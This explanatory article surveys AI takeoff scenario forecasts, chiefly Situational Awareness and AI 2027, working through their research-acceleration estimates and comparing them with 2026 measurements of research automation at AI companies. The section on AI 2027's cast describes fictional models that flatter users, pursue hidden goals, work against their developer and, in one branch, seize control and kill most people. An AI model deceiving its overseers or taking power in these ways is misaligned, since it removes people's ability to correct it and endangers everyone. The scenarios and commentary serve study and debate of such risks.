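# Scenario forecasts of AI takeoff driven by automated researchers inside AI companies

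## The scenarios and the terms they use

Scenario forecasts of AI takeoff are long, dated accounts of how AI companies might automate their own research and what might follow. Two have shaped most of the discussion. *Situational Awareness* (2024) is an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Both depend on the same mechanism. A company builds an *automated AI researcher*, an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher with little or no human help, and runs a very large number of copies of it to build a better one. The better one then takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

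*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, it lasts about nine months, from March to December 2027. A takeoff this fast, driven by AI systems improving the next ones, is usually called an *intelligence explosion*. Much of it happens through *internal deployment*, a company's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not the public can also use it. A software team that writes code with the model its employer sells is an ordinary case. Internal deployment matters more when a company keeps its strongest model in-house, as the leading company in *AI 2027* does from January 2027, so that outsiders judge the state of AI by older products.

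### Forecast, story and advice

A scenario forecast is a concrete story of one possible future, with dates, written to express and test a forecast. A probability forecast might instead give a 20% chance that some kind of AI exists by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, without describing how the world gets there. Every added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, so a scenario as specific as AI 2027 will almost certainly not happen as written. Its five authors accept this, and one of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

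A writer who always chooses the most likely next event does not achieve this, because the resulting scenario is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but over two years it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once. Lifland suspects that AI 2027 was still too calm.

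Some claims in a scenario matter more to its forecast than others. On the large points, such as the timing and how far the government steps in, the authors tried to depict what they thought most likely. For much of the rest, they had to pick one possibility. Lifland told AXRP that he would put perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals the AI systems have in the story. Showing that one plot turn is improbable therefore does little to undermine the forecast, which depends more on whether automated research would speed up progress in the way depicted.

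The AI Futures Project calls its forecasting task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, for the same reason that the US military games out a war over Taiwan. Working through a whole sequence of events reveals questions and connections that people miss when they discuss risks in the abstract. Concrete claims also let others check years later who was right.

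A recommendation sets out what people should do, and it can be good advice even if nobody expects them to take it. In its *Footnotes* to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project denies blending prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says it hopes the events it depicts never happen.

### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* relays his account that he was fired because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. In June he published the 165-page essay series and launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches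 human experts across intellectual work.

Aschenbrenner's central claim is that AI models could quite plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He based this largely on extending trends in two quantities. *Compute* is the computing power available to train AI systems, run them and do experiments. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods that give more capability from the same compute, such as a way to train an equally capable model on half the chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. He also allowed for gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out work on their own. Once AI systems could automate AI research,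 he expected hundreds of millions of them to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into one year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is an argued essay with dates in it, and only loosely a scenario. It also gives a good deal of advice, such as that AI companies should guard their secrets far better against Chinese espionage and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. His expectation that some form of US government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028 is part forecast and part advice, since he plainly also thinks that private companies cannot handle superintelligence. His argument from trends could be right even if his political argument is wrong, or vice versa.

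Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* said the series was 50,000 words long and called it a useful synthesis of conversations at the top of Silicon Valley. It also noted that Aschenbrenner, as an AI investor, was not a disinterested party and that his view of AGI was a minority one in the industry at the time. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson discussed the essays with him in September 2024 at a public seminar, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness*.

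### The cast of AI 2027

AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is also a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. By the AI Futures Project's own account, he got many things wrong in it but foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

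AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, with its American competitors three to nine months behind. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer and has far less compute. A developer's *lead* is the number of months it is ahead of another. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent is about six months in mid-2026 and two months by August 2027, after China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. The same lead represents a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. By August 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 25 times as fast as it would be without AI help, so a two-month lead represents a much larger difference than it did in 2025.

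OpenBrain numbers its models, and the plot follows from what each can do and who has access to it.

| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 | In-house at first, then on public release in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as top human experts at research engineering | In-house; China steals a copy in February |
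| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Superhuman coder; OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | In-house; a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, goes public in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research; 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed | In-house |

A *superhuman coder*, in the authors' sense, does the best engineer's coding for AI research, faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. That is less than an automated AI researcher. Agent-3 writes and tests the code, but OpenBrain's best human researchers still help to decide which experiments are worth running. Agent-4 does that better than they do. (The authors already call the copies of Agent-2 "automated researchers", which is a looser use of the phrase.)

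Agent-4 is also *misaligned*, meaning that it has goals other than those its developer meant to instil. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave, but training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of questions, cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up driven to do AI research and to gain knowledge and influence, with almost no concern for what people want. Agent-3's misalignment is milder. It flatters its users and tries to look good to OpenBrain, but unlike Agent-4 it does not work against the company.

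When OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to continue at nearly full speed, and the story splits into two branches. In the race branch, they continue, and by 2030 misaligned AI systems run the economy and kill almost everyone. In the slowdown branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down, and its successors stay under the control of a fairly small group of humans.

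### How the authors arrived at it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team started at the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote the scenario up to mid-2025, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then threw the result away and started again, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say they did many times.

The scenario draws on comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations. Each exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include congressional staffers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (The AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives larger totals, with over 30 runs of the exercise and hundreds of reviewers.) Play begins at the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, because the authors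 regard this as the last point at which their story is anywhere near a robust prediction. The exercises can therefore inform the account of what governments and companies do next, but they are not evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive by then.

The number of reviewers also needs careful interpretation, since people can comment on a draft without agreeing with it. The project's acknowledgements include Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods. He said he had read "a little piece of it in draft", and in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* he compared the result to a thriller.

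AI 2027 was published with numerical forecasts on compute, security, timelines, takeoff and the goals of AI systems, but the story was only partly based on them. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast and the work on AI goals came early and went almost directly into the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. They helped to space the milestones, but otherwise mostly explained reasoning that the authors had already followed. Errors in the timelines model therefore undermine the 2027 date less than they would if the date had been derived from the model, but the model is also weaker evidence for that date.

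AI 2027 is less certain about 2027 than about the period before it. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends. During 2027, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The scenario describes this pace as a rough median and considers it plausible that the change could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

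### Why there are two endings

The authors wrote the race branch first, as the continuation they found most plausible. They then went back to the committee's decision and, leaving everything before that point unchanged, looked for the most likely path to an outcome with humans still in control. Lifland told AXRP that the team added this second ending to see which decisions separated success from failure, and because a single ending might have made them look more certain of disaster than they were.

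The slowdown branch was harder to write. The authors tried for some time to construct a version in which humanity survives even if two or three months are too short to solve the alignment problem, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. In the published version, OpenBrain's new methods happen to work, though no one in the story has had time to be sure of that. The authors consider this path conceivable but say it involves more luck than they would like, and they explicitly do not offer it as a roadmap. The AI Futures Project endorses slowing down rather than racing at the fork, but rejects many of the other choices in both branches.

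### What the year in the title means

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, and not their median, the date by which they gave a 50% chance. The two can be far apart when an event is uncertain and could come much later. Someone might put 15% on 2027 and less on every other year, and still expect the event to come after 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median dates for AGI when the scenario was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the drafting began, which is how the story got its date.

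The distinction was in a footnote from the start, but the title was more visible. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, later implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, and some compared the old mode with newer medians as if they were the same statistic. The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025 and have revised their dates several times since publication.

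### Reception, and a sequel that does recommend

Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, recommended it but cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it "really impressive", though Larsen used to do research at that institute. Lifland was pleased with the attention but disappointed that so few people responded with good alternative scenarios and that so many readers focused on the year.

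The LessWrong post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that, whatever its authors intended, readers broadly took *AI 2027* as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The authors' disclaimers do not fully answer this objection, because a vivid story of a close race can make racing seem natural even to readers who know that its authors advise against it.

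In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the recommendations it had promised in *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including four of the five who wrote AI 2027.

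## How automated researchers inside a company speed up AI progress

An AI company has to divide a limited stock of chips among running copies of its automated researcher, running the experiments those copies design, training the next model, and everything else it does. The feedback loop starts when the copies find a better algorithm, such as one that trains an equally capable model with half the compute. The company can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, which then does better research. A model that needs less compute to run also lets the same chips support more copies or faster ones. The next improvement should therefore come sooner, unless the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the researchers' ability to find them.

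*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how a leading company would divide its compute. It measures compute in units of the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 (race branch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
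| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of compute for running AI researchers stops at 6% because a larger share would leave the company with too much labour and too few chips for experiments. Experiments use the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s in 2024 and over 5 million by the end of 2027. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast, but it shows that the authors expected experiments to be scarce from the outset.

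Some of the research goes into training methods that work as a loop. In AI 2027, one of OpenBrain's breakthroughs of March 2027 is a better form of *iterated distillation and amplification*. The company lets a model use far more compute than usual on a problem, by thinking for longer or making many attempts in parallel, and keeps only the best answers. It then trains a new model to produce equally good answers using the usual amount of compute, and repeats the process with that model. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go in this way. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. AI 2027 assumes that by that year models can also judge less clear-cut work well enough. This assumption is important because nobody can quickly check whether a research idea was good.

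### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates the number of automated researchers from the number of chips. Aschenbrenner expected the training clusters of 2027 to hold the equivalent of more than 10 million A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and companies to have many more chips for running models. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that the cost per token of running the best model would stay roughly the same. After setting some chips aside for experiments and training, he estimated that the rest could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers day and night. Together they would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, which fits his remark that the chips could generate an entire internet's worth of text daily.

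These are human equivalents, not copies. A company could instead run 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner also expected the AI researchers to make themselves 10 or 100 times faster early on. He pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast with similar results on reasoning tests. Finding that gain had taken only a few hundred human researchers.

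At Aschenbrenner's normal rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of algorithmic progress makes algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. Fitting that decade into one year means progressing ten times faster. He thought this conservative because it assumes that a million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress only tenfold. If speed rises as a fixed power of effort, it is proportional to the sixth root of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort makes research less than 50% faster. By the same rule, 1 million human equivalents instead of 100 million would still make progress almost five times as fast as normal. His conclusion therefore depends less on the headcount than on how much extra researchers speed up progress, which can't be estimated from the number of chips.

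Aschenbrenner thought the most important potential limit on automated researchers was compute for experiments, which is why he expected a tenfold speed-up and not a million-fold one. The last part of a researcher's job may also be hard to automate. If a company automates 70% of the work and people do the other 30% at their old pace, research can't go much more than three times faster. His best guess was that this difficulty would delay progress by a couple of years, with the tenfold acceleration coming by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He doubted that algorithms were close to any fundamental limit, because current ones are still crude and biology suggests that much more efficient ones are possible.

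Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner accepted this, but argued that the field has never needed anything like a million-fold increase in effort to keep up its pace, and that it would be an odd coincidence if the extra labour were just enough to keep progress constant. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it is much less useful for judging how long the acceleration would last. For that, Aschenbrenner relied on his own reading of the evidence about diminishing returns and on the size of the initial boost.

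He credited his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling counterargument, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies. This may be because academics lack the companies' chips and unpublished methods, both of which an in-house AI researcher would have. But if the shortage of chips is the main reason, a vast number of new researchers sharing the company's existing chips may not add much either.

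### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 also treats headcount as secondary and tracks the speed of research directly. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the *progress multiplier* as the number of weeks a company would need, without help from any AI newer than 2024, to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI help. The measure covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but leaves out gains from training on more chips.

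| Date in the story | Model | Copies | Speed relative to a human | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | – | – | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | – | – | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | – | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | – | – | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | About 50 times | About 50 |

In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 top human coders sped up 30 times. That is four copies per coder, although a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland puts the ratio at about eight. By June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run the copies and 25% for their experiments. Most of its human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, but the best of them still have better judgement than Agent-3 about some research questions, and research would slow by half without them.

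Dean forecasts more copies than the story does, rising from 300,000 early in 2027 to 600,000 at the end of the year. Part of the difference comes from the company's choice between running more copies and running faster ones. On 1,000 of the specialised chips that Dean imagines for 2027, it could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each faster copy works 30 times as quickly, but total output falls by a factor of about 15 because fewer copies share each reading of the model from the chip's memory. Running fewer, faster copies can still be worthwhile when each step of a project depends on the result of the last.

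OpenBrain's 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed are equivalent to 6 million people thinking at normal speed, far below Aschenbrenner's 100 million. Some of the gap comes from different units. AI 2027 puts human thinking at 10 words a second, at least six times Aschenbrenner's figure, so each copy counts for fewer people. OpenBrain also runs its AI researchers on a small share of its chips. Yet Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year is a multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain reaches in June 2027. Such different headcounts can lead to the same speed-up because, in both forecasts, bottlenecks rather than the supply of labour set the pace.

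A multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers, so progress can level off soon even when the multiplier is very high. Suppose that human researchers would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year until they hit a limit after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI researchers would halve the cost every 3.65 days and hit the same limit after 18 to 37 days.

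### From algorithmic progress to total progress

OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June 2027 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and the AI researchers don't speed up the delivery of chips.

At Aschenbrenner's rates, compute and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude in a normal year, or one in total. If algorithmic progress is multiplied by 10, algorithms contribute five and compute still contributes half, so total progress is 5.5 times the normal rate. By the same calculation, March's multiplier of 4 gives an overall speedup of 2.5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland give as roughly 2, and September's multiplier of 50 gives about 25. As the multiplier rises, compute's share of progress becomes negligible and the overall speedup is about half the multiplier.

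OpenBrain therefore stops launching giant new training runs, which would have to wait for chips, and instead keeps training its existing model almost continuously.

The even split is a rough historical estimate, and the calculation assumes the two halves are independent, which they may not be. Some critics think much algorithmic progress consists of adapting methods to larger amounts of compute. If so, a company that sped up its algorithmic research while its compute grew at the usual rate would find fewer worthwhile improvements.

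### Why labour grows so much more than progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into running experiments, which includes writing the code, and choosing them, which includes interpreting the results. A superhuman coder takes over only the first part. By their definition, a company with a superhuman coder can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. They estimate that this makes coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up far less, because experiments take as long to run as before and people still have to discuss the results and choose what to do next.

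Most of the gain comes from using chips better. When code is ready almost at once, a company can use all its chips for its most valuable project without leaving them idle between experiments. The authors guess this makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster. The coders can also redesign experiments to need less compute, which adds a factor of 1.2 to 2, and waste less compute by catching bugs early and stopping failed runs, which adds another factor of 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments, which test several things at once, add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. However, copies of one model share blind spots, which might reduce the speedup by up to 20%. The factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The authors settle on 5, though the story uses 4.

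A superhuman AI researcher has the same advantages in number and speed, and also matches the best human at everything else in AI research, including choosing experiments. Its multiplier is 25. The main derivation starts with a company whose entire staff works 30 times faster, which leaves a thirtieth as much compute for each hour they work. The authors guess that leading AI researchers would work at 40% of their present pace with a tenth of their compute, and extrapolate to 22% with a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7, though their formula yields 26%, which would make it nearly 8. They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and roughly halve the product to account for the loss of diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

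The evidence behind these numbers is thin, as the authors admit. They got the 40% by lowering the 60% median from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. For the factor of 2.5, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the authors took the square root because real companies already employ some of their best people.

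The authors also estimated a multiplier of 24 from a different survey, of five current or former staff of leading AI companies. This is close to the estimate of 26, but the two are not fully independent because both include the same factor of 2.5. The authors also tried extending the list of factors they had used for the superhuman coder. This gave a multiplier of 417, which they set aside as too high, though they acknowledge that it counts somewhat against the 5 they got from the original list.

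By definition, a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher have the same number of copies running at the same speed, so the whole increase in the multiplier from 5 to 25 comes from being better at the parts of research other than coding. The story follows the same pattern. Between March and September 2027, the number of copies times their speed grows by a factor of 2.5, while the multiplier grows by a factor of about 12. OpenBrain has more coding labour than it can use by March, and it then mostly gains *research taste*, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

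This is also how Kokotajlo and Lifland answer an argument from Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up only part of a process. If a task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, the argument goes, research can never go more than ten times faster. They reply that this holds only if the researchers go on doing the same experiments. Even if carrying out experiments took half of everyone's time and AI couldn't help with that, an AI that was superb at choosing experiments could more than double the pace of research, because the company would learn more from each one. The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on research taste, which OpenBrain finds hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. The reviewer in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* wanted the scenario to include more detail about the specific activities that make up AI research,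 so that readers could see which abilities an AI would need to speed them up.

### From one milestone to the next

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the length of the takeoff by estimating how long people alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from one milestone to the next. They then divide that time by the AI speed-up, which grows along the way.

The authors give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the step from one to the other takes no time. They give a 25% chance that the step requires new training environments that use no more compute than the old ones, which people would take about 2 years to build. They give a 30% chance that it requires environments that use much more compute, and a 30% chance that it requires a new scientific idea, such as a way to learn from less data. People would take about 5 years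 in either of these last two cases. Overall, the authors estimate a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

The multiplier is 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end. If it grows exponentially over time, its average is (25 − 5) / ln 5, or about 12.4. Four years of human research then take 4 / 12.4 = 0.32 years, or just under four months. The simulation, which also includes the 15% chance that the step takes no time, gives a median of 0.3 years. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher would then arrive in July. In the story, it arrives in August.

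| Step | Time with humans only (median and 80% range) | Multiplier, start to end | Time with AI help (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

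On a logarithmic scale, the gap in ability between the *superintelligent AI researcher* in the table and the company's best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and the median one.

The human-only times grow because of diminishing returns. The 19-year estimate assumes that equal improvements in research ability need equal proportional increases in the total research ever done. Measured in years of research at the 2025 pace, that total is estimated at about 10 when an AI matches the company's median researcher and 15 when one matches its best, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone requires twice as large an improvement, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years.

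The loop keeps accelerating only if the researchers' ability grows faster than these demands. Economists and forecasters summarise this in a number, *r*, which is how many times the AI systems' research ability doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model they build on, started with a best guess of 2 and had lowered it to 1.2 by the time they published.

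The disagreement is largely about what to measure. Davidson looks mainly at how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that the older algorithm could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute. They also think his allowance for such abilities, a doubling of *r*, is too small. They may be right, but these abilities are hard to measure, so their higher figure relies more on intuition than his does.

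If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the simulation's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, and its 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. That range is far wider than the story's own margin of up to five times faster or slower. The authors suspect that the late end is too late, but they find it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically before reaching superintelligence if training compute stayed fixed, as the simulation assumes. The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which are among the least certain numbers in the forecast. The authors consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected the first step in the table to take 0.55 years and the second to take a year.

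The small multipliers before March 2027 instead help determine when the superhuman coder arrives. The authors have since lowered them. A newer model from AI Futures (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did, in significant part because it models AI as speeding up research less before that point. About three months later, AI Futures moved its forecast part of the way back, and Kokotajlo's median for this milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

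### Whether experiments are the scarce input

Many critics think even these bottlenecks are too mild. They argue that a company learns which algorithms work mainly by running experiments, so a huge staff of automated researchers would spend most of its time waiting for chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a version of this objection from Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Erdil and Barnett argue that *r* is probably near 1 or below it once you account for the need for experiments and data. If it starts above 1, they think it soon falls, and the whole explosion yields less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with the 100,000-fold gain Aschenbrenner expected.

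Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that good researchers get much more out of the same chips. Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also describes a senior researcher who kept telling an intern to skip an experiment because the result was predictable. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to the very high pay of top staff and to their survey, which found a sixfold gap between a company of the best researchers and one of median researchers with the same compute. This is decent evidence that skill can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, but much weaker evidence for a multiplier of 50, which requires AI systems' judgement to keep improving after it matches that of the best humans. If AI systems write code superbly but remain only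 average at choosing experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates imply a multiplier of around 5.

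## How measured research automation compares with the scenarios

AI 2027's early multipliers, 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, are small enough to compare with what real companies have achieved. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on the automation of their own research. Most of these figures show how much of the work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much sooner the results arrive.

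### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic sorted its AI research and development by level of automation. The share of work that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. One of the company's platforms had about 30,000 agents running at once. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models made the ratings, so the results depend on how well the models judge their own contribution. A constant bias would distort the size of the share more than its trend, but nobody outside the company has checked either.

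OpenAI announced in the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

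The share of work that Claude leads is different from a progress multiplier. Suppose that the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude leads used to take up 26% of people's time and now takes none. Research would then go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because some of that work may be tasks that people would not have done before, or may finish early and then have to wait for an experiment. It could also be larger, because the 26% excludes Claude's help with the rest of the work.

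Figures on code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had earlier guessed that at a 90% share, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. Redwood prefers to measure such gains by *serial labour acceleration*, which is how many times faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally well off without AI. The post calls a fourfold acceleration in this sense very unlikely, and says that believing in it would mean expecting powerful AI much sooner.

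Speed also matters less if the research is poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In both cases the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit AI 2027's assumption that AI masters coding well before it acquires research taste.

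### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Anthropic has a reason to measure the pace of progress as well as the share of work AI does, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and research automation must be a plausible cause.

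In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible.

In May, the nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and their risks, concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then gave METR much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated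 that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

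The main public evidence is faster growth in the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be recovery from a slow start, and METR warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

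The acceleration is also much harder to see from outside the companies. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds METR's result unsurprising but accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of its own index found steady growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the same month, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*.

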